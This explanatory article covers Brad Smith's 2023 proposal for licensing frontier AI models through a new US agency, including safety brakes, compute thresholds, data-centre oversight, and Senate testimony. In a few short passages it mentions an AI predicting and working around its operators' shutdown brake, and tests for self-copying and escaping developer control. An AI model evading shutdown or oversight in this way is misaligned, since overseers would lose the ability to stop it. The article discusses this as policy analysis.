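# Brad Smith's proposal for licensing highly capable AI models and a new agency

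## What Brad Smith proposed in 2023, and why

In May 2023 Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, proposed that the United States require a government licence for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and create a new agency to issue it. A licence here is permission that a company must get before it acts, such as before it releases a model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Smith wanted the requirement to cover only a small number of frontier models. He presented the proposal on 25 May in a speech in Washington and in Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). The licence was part of a larger plan that put separate legal duties on AI applications, the models beneath them and the data centres that run those models.

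### The setting in spring 2023

Smith is a lawyer who has spent much of his career dealing with governments. He joined Microsoft in 1993, became general counsel in 2002 and then worked for a decade to settle the company's antitrust disputes, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's biography, *Brad Smith*. The Conference Board's profile, also titled *Brad Smith*, gives the size of his staff as roughly 2,000 and lists AI among the subjects on which he represents the company in public. He still held the post in September 2026, when Microsoft also moved its communications staff under him, as Bishop reported in *Internal memos* (2026).

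The San Francisco company OpenAI prompted the proposal by releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a foundation model, which means that it was trained on very broad data and many applications can use it. Engineers had previously used labelled examples to build a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation. Microsoft explained that a single foundation model could summarise a speech, moderate a chat and write computer code. A law written for one kind of product therefore no longer corresponded to a single piece of software.

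Microsoft had a strong commercial interest in GPT-4. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, but added that it had no board seat and did not control the company. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) put the investment at $10 billion. Microsoft had also built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. The machine, in a data centre west of Des Moines, Iowa, had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Microsoft had been using GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, since February 2023.

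Altman had asked for licensing before Smith did. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing with testing for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away, Altman agreed. Senator John Kennedy then asked for specific reforms, and Altman named a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control) and independent audits. In his written testimony he was a little softer, referring to "licensing or registration requirements".

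Smith told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. Artificial general intelligence means a single system that can match people at most intellectual work.

Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and backed a new regulator to run the scheme. It did not repeat his limit. It wrote of "today's highly capable AI models", so it evidently counted some existing systems among those that might need a licence. Other large companies disagreed with Altman and Microsoft. At the hearing where Altman spoke, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology, and said she did not think a new agency was necessary. When pressed, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. In a policy paper that month, Google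 asked existing regulators to update their rules but did not call for a new agency (Kahn, 2023, *Microsoft*, in *Fortune*).

### The five points of the blueprint

The white paper made five recommendations, and licensing belongs to the third.

1. **Build on existing safety frameworks.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Microsoft promised to apply it to all its AI services, and asked for an executive order under which vendors of critical AI systems to the government would have to attest that they did the same.
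2. **Require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure.** People must be able to slow or stop a system that runs, say, part of the electricity grid.
3. **Match the law to the architecture of the technology.** Existing law would govern applications, while new law, with licences, would govern highly capable models and the data centres behind them.
4. **Promote transparency and academic access.** Microsoft promised an annual transparency report and supported a public register of high-risk AI systems, labels on AI-generated content and publicly funded computing power for researchers.
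5. **Form public-private partnerships.** Governments, companies and non-profit groups would use AI against problems that the technology itself worsens, such as deceptive video.

### One chatbot, three layers of law

Smith called the third point the most substantive part of the paper. Its premise is that different organisations control different parts of an AI product, so the law should give each of them the duties it can carry out. The reason, Smith (2023) wrote a month later in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, is that those closest to a decision about design, deployment or use understand its context best and can do most to reduce the risk. He conceded that the European Union's negotiations over its AI law had shown how hard it is to assign duties this way in practice.

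Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, shows how the layers fit together. A user types a question into the application, which adds its own instructions and search results and sends everything to GPT-4, the model. GPT-4 computes a reply on specialised chips in a data centre, and the application filters and displays it. Microsoft controls the application and the data centre, and OpenAI trained the model. A bank could rent access to GPT-4 from Microsoft and build a different chatbot on it without ever handling the model or the chips.

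| Layer | In the example | Law that Smith wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Bing Chat, or a bank's chatbot | Existing law, which courts and existing agencies would enforce |
| Model | GPT-4 | New law: safety requirements before release, a licence to deploy, monitoring afterwards |
| Data centre | The Microsoft facilities that train and run GPT-4 | New law: a licence for the operator, with conditions on security, export controls and safety |

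Smith's example for the top layer was mortgage lending, where American law already forbids banks to discriminate by race. A bank might hand its lending decisions to an AI system that then unlawfully turns down Black applicants. In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his Washington speech, Smith said he could not imagine a lawyer doing well in court by arguing that "a machine made us do it". The statute applies to the lending decision whatever tool the bank used, and it already defines the wrong and who is responsible for it. Microsoft also argued for regulating at this level because, in many cases, nobody can test a model's effects on particular groups of people until it is put to a specific use.

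Microsoft accepted that applying existing law to AI would require agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to hire AI specialists, and that judges and legislators would need training. Senator Chris Coons went further at the May hearing, saying that existing regulators lacked resources and many of the statutory powers they needed. Montgomery, whose own position depended on those regulators, agreed. Mortgage lending is a favourable example because the relevant statute is old and clear, so it does not show that the law is equally ready in every other field.

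Smith did want new law for the two lower layers. Before deploying a highly capable model, a developer would have to tell the new agency about its tests and meet safety requirements. It could then run the model only in a licensed data centre. The data centre's operator would have its own duties, including checks on customers, an idea Smith borrowed from banking.

The plan touched Microsoft's own business at every level, and Smith acknowledged that "we fit in at every layer". Critics thought this gave Microsoft an advantage. GeekWire pointed out that the company had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance, and that few rivals could match such resources in a licensing process. Kahn reported the wider fear of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep competitors out. Smith replied that start-ups would write applications, that many people would create models and that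 any company could build and run its own data centre. His answer is fair for applications, which would need no licence, but weaker for models and data centres, because the right to apply for a licence does little for a firm that cannot afford to meet the conditions.

### Safety brakes

Smith used "safety brake" to mean a built-in way for people to stop or disengage an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. He took the idea from elevators, which the public in the 1850s thought too dangerous to ride. At the 1854 New York World's Fair, the inventor Elisha Otis rode a platform up above the crowd and cut the cable, and his brake stopped the fall. Smith argued that people accept a dangerous machine once engineers have given it a reliable way to stop, and that the law can require one, as it does for school buses.

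The government would first define which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. A power company's customer-service chatbot would not need one. The brake would have to be part of the design, and operators would have to test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, which would have a separate way to shut them down if the operator failed to stop a malfunction.

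Microsoft itself raised a weakness in the analogy. A falling elevator does nothing to defeat its brake, but an AI system more capable than its operators might predict their response and work around it. Microsoft responded by citing outside tests. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude and concluded that neither was then capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft recognized that this result covered only those two models in early 2023, and used that limit to argue that the most capable models needed rules of their own.

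### The case for regulating the model

IBM's alternative would have regulated only the applications of AI. Hirono pointed out to Montgomery at the hearing that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, so it is hard to separate the two with a rule based on use. Smith's plan kept the use-based rules and added a second set for hazards that a model carries into every application built on it. He gave four reasons for the addition, some better supported by evidence than others.

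Smith began with the difficulty of predicting AI models' abilities. Microsoft wrote that as developers made models larger, some abilities appeared that neither it nor others had forecast and that smaller versions had not shown. If that is right, a regulator cannot list all the dangerous uses in advance, because the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. Most of the case for a separate licence rests on this premise. Microsoft had been testing GPT-4 since late summer 2022 and was well placed to know, but the white paper gives no example, measurement or citation to support it.

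The next premise, that developers discover some of a model's limits only after release, has better support, though the evidence is in another part of the document. Before launching the new Bing, Microsoft and OpenAI red teamed the bare model, attacking it to provoke harmful answers, and a team of specialists then did many more rounds on the application. Microsoft still learned only from the public preview that very long conversations could make the chatbot repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone, so it capped the number of exchanges in a session. Altman similarly admitted in his written testimony that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure before deployment.

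The Bing episode is evidence that months of expert testing can miss faults that ordinary users bring out. But the fault was more embarrassing than dangerous, and Microsoft first addressed it with a limit in the application. The episode also supports monitoring after release more strongly than licensing before it, because an examiner could have missed the same fault before release.

Smith's third reason was that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint. Microsoft praised the American companies at the frontier for the high standards they had set themselves, and cited no case of a developer cutting corners. It argued that nobody who builds or runs AI is accountable unless the law binds them, and gave the example of social media, which technologists had celebrated during the Arab Spring and which hostile actors had turned against democracy within five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive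 scientist who testified beside Altman, said that OpenAI had once promised to work free of any need for financial return but had since become largely beholden to Microsoft. He also said that competition between search engines had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products and play down safety. These were assertions too, but Marcus identified commercial pressure as the cause, and Microsoft was one of the companies applying it.

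The last premise was that some actors will use AI as a weapon and others will underestimate its risks. Microsoft called this a "simple truth" and offered no incident in support. Elsewhere the paper described Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine in February 2022, which show that states use new technology in war, but not that anyone had yet misused a frontier model. Few readers would dispute the premise, but it is less clear what an American licence could do about a hostile developer abroad. Microsoft admitted that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could easily move them across a border. Domestic rules would therefore not be enough. In June Smith asked the G7 governments to include licensing in a voluntary international code, which each country would then write into its own system.

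## How a model would obtain a licence, and where the procedure could fail

Smith's procedure would begin before training, when a developer determined whether the law covered its next model, and would continue after release. Microsoft never drafted the procedure as a statute and acknowledged that its early ideas needed more work, and most of the difficulties lie in the questions it left unanswered.

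### Which models would need a licence

Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, but it didn't propose a number. It called compute an imperfect stand-in for ability and wanted to move "in short order" to a capability threshold, which would cover models based on what they can do.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the law draws the line at 10²⁶ operations, a figure that a federal reporting rule used later in 2023. Engineers estimate the training compute of a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, with a short formula:

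training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). About two process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developer needs a licence. A rival might then find a method that halves the compute.

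| Model | Training operations | Ability | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | High | Yes |
| Rival's, with the better method | 6 × 10²⁵ | Equally high | No |
| A third firm's, badly trained | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Mediocre | Yes |

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan illustrated how fast this can happen in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They wrote that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 15 months. If the compute needed for a language model fell at that rate, a developer could match the original model while staying below the threshold after about four months. Matching a model that had used ten times the threshold would take a little over four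 years. Language models may not follow the same trend as image classifiers, but Microsoft also expected better algorithms to make the threshold less effective. The agency could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more models that nobody worries about.

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it measures what the law is meant to address, but it is much harder to write. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a test is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes not technically feasible.

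Replacing the compute threshold entirely with capability tests looks like a mistake. Microsoft wanted developers to notify the agency before large training runs, when there is no model to test yet. It argued for licensing on the grounds that developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will do, but they can calculate its compute in advance. A workable law would probably keep the compute threshold to trigger notice and testing, and use the test results to decide on the licence.

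When Smith testified in September 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should cover only the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith replied that people in industry, government and universities were still working on that question, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. A threshold that rises as models improve would keep the number of licences small, but it would release last year's models from the rules even though they are no less dangerous than before. A fixed threshold would require more licences as computing becomes cheaper.

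Some later work no longer tries to define which models the law should cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that a statute for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of models or uses. A large company would then stay under the law even if it halved its training compute, but a small company with a dangerous model would fall outside it.

### A licence to train or a licence to deploy

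Microsoft was inconsistent about what the licence would permit. The text of its blueprint referred to a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, but in its chart the safety requirements came before release and the licence covered only deployment, for permitted uses. When Ossoff pressed Smith on this, Smith answered that it should "mostly" be a licence to deploy, and that developers might have to disclose to an independent authority when a training run begins and ends.

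Ossoff then asked who would hold the licence if Microsoft put a GPT model into its Office software. Smith indicated that the model would need a licence before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. One licence would therefore cover every product built on the model, although Smith also said that some of the highest-risk applications should need their own licences.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the hearing's best argument for licensing deployment. He said the parameters of even very large models fit on a large USB drive, and that people who cannot create models in the United States will create them elsewhere. Regulators can therefore control use more easily than creation. The argument is reasonable, though it also suited Nvidia's business, which includes selling chips for training.

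The procedure's weakness is the period between the end of training and the grant of the licence, when the developer can already use the model internally and a thief can copy it. The agency learns of a training run through disclosure but has no power to stop it. A licence to train would give it that power, but the agency would have to decide before there was a model to examine.

### The comparison with aircraft

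Smith compared the deployment licence to aviation certification. Boeing builds a plane, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it as safe before United Airlines can fly it. He imagined an agency doing the same for a future "GPT-12". To keep the government from slowing everything down, he proposed combining industry standards for training with national regulation and some international coordination, as he said civil aviation had done since the 1940s. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) added that a plane can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit on the way, and that an AI system found safe in one country should likewise qualify in another.

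The comparison holds for the order of events. A manufacturer tests the product, a regulator checks it once on behalf of many customers, and monitoring continues while they use it. The comparison also suits an industry with few producers.

The comparison with aviation fits less well on what the regulator would check. Aviation engineers broadly agree on what a safe flight is. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) identifies the lack of technical consensus on standards as a problem for AI regulation in general, and for licensing it points to the difficulty of defining standards that do not depend on the application. A bank's chatbot and a virology assistant can run on the same model and fail in quite different ways.

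In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and his Harvard co-author Carson Ezell (2024) concluded that a simple version of the approval system for medicines would suit frontier models badly, because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms involve Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for risks to which nobody can attach probabilities. Unlike a drug regulator, which knows roughly what a trial should measure, an AI agency would partly have to guess what to test for.

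Senator Richard Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of other countries looking to the United States for a redesign and approval. The case also shows a limit of certification, since the plane had been certified before the crashes. After the crashes, authorities could ground the aircraft. An AI agency could similarly order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

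### What the developer would have to show

Before a large training run, the developer would notify the agency. The developer would assess the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities, have its own staff and outside experts test it extensively, and stop at several checkpoints. The agency would then set the terms of release according to the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could manage it. It might, for instance, approve a model for vetted laboratories but not for the public. After release, the developer would keep checking that the safeguards worked and that people could still control the model, and would share important developments with the agency.

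These are sensible headings, and Smith wrote in September only that a licence "may require" most of them. But they describe activities, and Microsoft did not specify what results would be good enough for a licence. For example, outside testers might find that a model helps a novice through half the steps of a dangerous experiment. The blueprint does not specify whether the agency should then refuse the licence, limit it, or ask for better safeguards and another test. Nor did Microsoft explain who would choose and pay the outside experts, or how much a developer could alter a licensed model before it needed a new licence.

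Smith recognised the danger of delay, but the standards and coordination he proposed would not oblige the agency to decide by a set date. A six-month review could use up much of a model's commercial life, while a very short one could turn the test into a formality.

The blueprint also provides no way for a developer to appeal if the agency refuses its application or withdraws its licence, which matters legally as well as commercially. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the grounds on which developers could challenge model licensing in American courts. It finds that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. Procedural due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure, is more demanding because the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A statute would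 have to specify whether that happens when the developer finishes training, when the model passes its tests or only when the agency grants the licence.

A government might also lack the staff to judge the tests. Stanford HAI favoured third-party audits under government oversight and mandatory reports of harmful incidents, because officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) went further, proposing that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. In return, these developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. This would spare the state much of the technical work, but it would leave out any developer who preferred the risk of a lawsuit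 to an inspection. Smith wanted a licence partly because he did not think society should depend on developers' willingness.

### Enforcement through the data centre

Microsoft expected the agency to enforce the rules through the data centres. Training a frontier model requires many specialised chips in one place, and these are easier to find than software. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hypothetical run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy 35,000 chips for about 100 days, which would be hard to hide from the data centre's owner.

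The operator of such a facility would need its own licence, which would require it to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and potentially for compliance with export controls, the legal limits on supplying listed technology abroad. It would also exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. Microsoft suggested operators might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so the agency could check whether the customer had the right licence.

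Microsoft called the related duties KY3C, after the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify identities, build risk profiles and monitor transactions:

- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a highly capable model may run it only in a licensed data centre.
- **Know your customer.** In sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer must know who is using the model. This could be the developer, the application provider or the data-centre operator.
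- **Know your content.** People should be able to tell when AI has produced or altered a video, image or recording, for example from a label or watermark.

Only the first two help to enforce the licence; the label protects the public from deception. At the hearing, Smith defended the banking model by saying that such rules had done a lot of good over 30 years, though they had not been perfect. The parallel is fairly close for identifying large customers but weaker for detecting what they are doing, because a bank sees the payment itself, while a data-centre operator may see only how many chips a customer rents and for how long. A developer could also split a training run among several operators, so the agency would have to combine their reports.

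Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that licensing would work for long. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licence requirement, and that the government would have to monitor more and more computers to find them as training became cheaper. They thought a threshold for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but would work for a few years at most. They cited Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, whose developers had trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, and put the cost below $1 million. That estimate requires a price near the bottom of the range they quoted. The run took about 553,000 chip-hours, which comes to $0.8 million at $1.44 an hour and $2.3 million at $4.10. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

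In a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Adam Thierer argued more broadly against controlling compute. He said that governments were spending heavily to expand their computing power and would ignore calls to restrict it, and that people could do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. He also told TIME (*The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*) that stopping unlicensed frontier training would take "Orwellian" surveillance.

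Thierer's point about home computers, for which he cited a 2016 article, is a weak objection to a rule for frontier models, because no one trains a model on 35,000 chips at home. Reports from a few dozen very large facilities would be a modest intrusion compared with what he feared. But he, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that once ordinary facilities can produce the same abilities, the government must either extend the surveillance or accept that the licence no longer covers them.

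### Whether the licence would protect large firms

Microsoft would benefit from "know your cloud" because the rule would require every developer of a highly capable model to use a licensed data centre, and Microsoft is one of the companies that would sell space in one. Smaller rivals would have to meet the conditions for the model and then either pay a licensed data centre operator, perhaps a competitor, or obtain a second licence to run their own.

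In *How Google and Microsoft’s push for regulation could stifle competition*, Thierer told the Washington Examiner that the licensing regime Microsoft and OpenAI wanted would "crush" new entrants. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded market concentration as a safety problem in itself. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, it can reject the same person at all of them.

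Microsoft had anticipated part of this, writing that a licensed facility need not belong to a giant cloud company and that developers would have several vendors to choose from. Smith also said that a company could build its own data centre, but this would weaken enforcement. The developer would then also be the operator who must report suspicious training runs, with no outside company checking on it.

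Smith gave a different answer when Kahn raised the objection in *The atom bomb or the airliner?*. He said that drivers need licences and millions of people still drive, and that governments write the rules, not companies. But a driving test is cheap and has a known pass mark, while Microsoft's proposed licence had no price or pass mark. Kahn thought Smith's aircraft comparison was more revealing: 192 countries had agreed on aviation standards, but only a handful of companies could compete in selling airliners, partly because the standards are so hard to meet.

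The harm to competition depends on where the threshold lies. A company that can pay for 35,000 chips can probably pay for lawyers and testers, so a high threshold would exclude few firms beyond those already excluded by cost. The harm grows if the agency lowers the threshold to keep up with better methods. Smith told Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one, but he proposed nothing specific to prevent that, such as lower fees or publicly funded testing for small applicants.

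### Open models and small dangerous ones

An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer could apply for a licence before publishing, and the agency could test the model then. But the developer would struggle to meet the later conditions, because once the weights are public it does not know its customers, cannot choose the data centre and cannot withdraw the model. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported fears that open models would be the first casualty of licensing, since a licence probably needs a single point of control.

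Smith said he imagined that governments could accommodate different kinds of models, and his written testimony listed the effect on open models among the "critical consequences" still to consider. He suggested building safeguards into data centres so that people could run open models there under protection. These safeguards would cover only people who use such a data centre, and Ossoff pointed out that someone could load a small model onto an offline device. The agency would therefore have to either refuse licences to highly capable open models or waive conditions that it imposed on closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan considered refusal the worse choice, because a diverse group of outsiders can find flaws in models that are open to examination, though they accepted that open models carry risks and need their own guardrails.

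Smith told Ossoff that GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and that it is relatively easy to regulate because such models are few. He then imagined a harder case, in which an academic uses fewer chips and less data to build an open model that does only four things well, but that someone could use to create the next virus to spread around the planet. Smith called this a "conundrum". A compute threshold would not cover such a model, and licensing every small model would burden thousands of harmless projects.

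The case is plausible. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery model on their own server. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The model was specialised and much smaller than the language models that Smith wanted to license. Brookings's *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* likewise calls licensing especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain scale.

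A capability threshold would cover Smith's academic in principle, but the agency would first have to learn that the model existed and then test it. It could narrow the search by asking for tests only in certain fields, such as pathogen and toxin design, whatever the model's size. Guha and colleagues argued that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might work better than controls on models. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers towards a pandemic pathogen substantially similar to those that chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise. Their comparison covers only chatbots from 2023, so it cannot settle how much a later model would help. But a person with a dangerous design would still need materials and a laboratory, and controls on those would apply whether the design came from a licensed model, an open model or a library.

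## Smith's support for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in the Senate

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a plan for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). The plan came less than four months after Smith published his blueprint and put licensing at the top. The two senators led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May, and on 12 September they publicly questioned Smith about the plan.

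### The framework's five headings

The one-page text from Senator Blumenthal's office has five headings: a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection of consumers and children.

The framework's licensing section would require companies to register with the oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with the same enforcement powers. It would also report on AI's economic effects, such as changes in employment,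 and keep a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to limit the regulatory capture that critics feared from Microsoft's plan.

The text does not specify whether the body would have the most important power, which is to refuse a licence to a company that ran all four programmes but whose new model did badly in tests. It also seems to attach the licence to the company, whereas Smith usually spoke of licensing a model. A company licence would be simpler to administer but a weaker check on a dangerous model from a well-run company.

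The framework's accountability section would let both the oversight body and injured people act against AI companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that courts recognise. Congress would clarify that AI falls outside Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It would also ban some harms directly, including sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

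Under its security heading, the framework calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. For transparency, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy and safety, and users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Under the last heading, people would get notice of AI decisions about them, a right to human review and more control over their data, and there would be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

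### What Smith endorsed, qualified and added

In his written testimony, Smith called the framework a "strong and positive step". He endorsed the licensing regime, the independent body, testing before deployment, and the separate duties for companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. He also welcomed the senators' attention to privacy, civil rights, children and deepfakes.

Smith was less definite about liability. He wrote that Congress should replace Section 230 with "new approaches that are a better fit for AI technology", but did not describe any, and he took no position on letting injured people sue. He also praised the senators for recognising the need for safety brakes, by which he meant a way to shut down an AI system that runs a power grid. The senators' examples were notice of an AI decision and the right to have a person review it.

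Smith's main reservation was that Congress still had to work through "hugely important details", including the effect on open models. In a GeekWire interview after the hearing, *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he again warned against a licence that only a few companies could get, calling it "a huge step backwards".

Smith most wanted to add a commitment to use AI in government. He pointed to the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia, who were already looking for ways to improve health care, education and public services with it, and told the senators that AI could make government cheaper as well as better. He supported this with the history of printing, which began in Germany. He credited the Dutch and English with embracing it first and linked that to their later economic success. The addition would also have benefited Microsoft, which sells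 software and cloud services to governments.

Smith also suggested that Congress take up the blueprint's purchasing rule, which would require companies selling critical AI systems to the government to attest that they followed NIST's framework. He suggested that the government later extend the rule to other contracts. The rule would need no new agency, but a company could avoid it by not selling to the government.

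### A wider licence than the blueprint's

In May, Microsoft had proposed leaving applications to existing law, apart from safety brakes for critical infrastructure. Smith went further before the Senate, telling Blumenthal that a licence was needed for frontier models and for "certain applications that are highest risk", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

| | Blueprint, May 2023 | Senators' framework | Smith's testimony |
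|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable general models | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| High-risk uses | Existing law, with safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Licence for developers of the models | Licence for some applications |
| Data centres for highly capable models | Licence | No licence mentioned | Licence |

It is hard to tell how much Smith conceded, because he never listed the applications he had in mind. In his written testimony, he included models that recognise patterns in images among those that needed no new legislation, but facial recognition, the senators' example of a high-risk use, depends on such models. He told Senator Ossoff that an application was high-risk if its decisions could affect, for example, people's privacy, civil liberties or children's rights. A mortgage-lending system might well fit that description, but Smith was still using mortgage lending to show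 that existing law was enough.

The data-centre licence was the largest part of Smith's plan that was missing from the senators' text. He asked for it again in his written testimony, where he called data centres a "key control point" for highly capable models.

### The new agency and the existing ones

Blumenthal asked Smith whether a licensing regime and an oversight body would be enough. Smith answered that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" because a company could not release a model or application until it had passed the government's check, which he called "real accountability". But he said licensing could not address every issue, because AI could cause harm in many fields, and he thought it would be a mistake to expect one agency to deal with them all.

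Smith's example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He did not want the AI agency to approve every new drug, so the FDA would need its own ability to assess AI. If a company designed a medicine with a frontier model, the new agency would license the model and the FDA would decide whether the medicine was safe and effective. The FDA's experts know how to judge a clinical trial, and they could learn little about a particular drug from the model's licence.

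The division is less clear for a chatbot that gives medical advice. The FDA might regulate it as a medical tool while the new agency licensed it as a high-risk application, and Smith did not explain which decision would prevail if they disagreed. In reply, Blumenthal agreed that the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies had rules relevant to AI, but he wanted the new body to adapt some and adopt others, which would increase the overlap. A statute would have to resolve that overlap, or a company could face two sets of tests for one product.

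Blumenthal also responded to colleagues who thought existing law was enough. He said Congress already had general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, but nobody would argue that those laws made specific rules for car safety or medical devices unnecessary. The comparison supports specific rules for AI, though not necessarily a new agency to write them.

### Dally's case for regulating use

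William Dally of Nvidia also accepted licensing, but for services. His written *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023) noted that medicine, banking and driving already required licences and argued that AI services in high-risk sectors should too. He softened this in his spoken statement, saying that such services "could be" licensed "when necessary". He told Ossoff that the rules should depend on the application, because an error by a model that chooses a medical procedure could be grave, while an error by one that controls a building's temperature might only waste some power.

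Dally argued that because models are portable, regulators can control their use more easily than their creation. This conflicted with Smith's position less than it seemed to, because Smith also mainly wanted a licence to deploy models. They disagreed mainly about whether a general model should need approval before anyone had chosen a use for it. Dally's rule works for a medical model or a thermostat because each has one job, but GPT-4 had thousands of uses.

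Dally himself wrote that the next generation of frontier models might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities", and this possibility was Smith's main reason for licensing the model itself. Dally still thought the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House were a solid start. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction because, he argued, an AI system can affect only what people connect it to. That is reassuring only if people choose those connections carefully, and a model becomes more useful as they connect it to more things.

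He also denied that any country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development, which is close to the opposite of Smith's view of data centres. If American companies could not sell chips abroad, he said, customers would buy them elsewhere, programmers would write software for the foreign chips, and the United States would lose its lead. Smith replied that a company should refuse some sales even if a competitor would make them, because it needed clear principles about how people used its technology.

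This was a respectable moral position, but it did not answer Dally's factual claim. How much that claim matters depends on the purpose of the licence. An American agency could require approval for any model offered to American customers, wherever it was trained, but would have much less power over models trained and used abroad.

### Hartzog's half measures

Smith ended his opening statement by agreeing with the third witness, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, that this was no time for half measures. When Senator Hirono asked what that meant, Smith said they would have to define a half measure, but everyone could probably agree half measures were not good enough. Hartzog defined the term more precisely, telling the hearing that a half measure was a necessary step that gave the illusion of having done enough while leaving a company's business model and financial incentives unchanged.

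In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), Hartzog argued that industry had used procedures such as audits, assessments and certifications to turn privacy and consumer law into "a managerial box-checking exercise". He said these procedures were no substitute for liability when AI harmed people. He recommended holding developers responsible for defective design and imposing duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which would stop a company from using its systems against the people who relied on them. He also favored banning some practices, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring.

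Hartzog wrote that licensing could make a company prove itself trustworthy before it entered the market, and that a new federal agency could coordinate the protections. But he wanted the licence to come with strong liability and substantive duties, so that companies would have to justify their systems instead of leaving the public to bear the risk.

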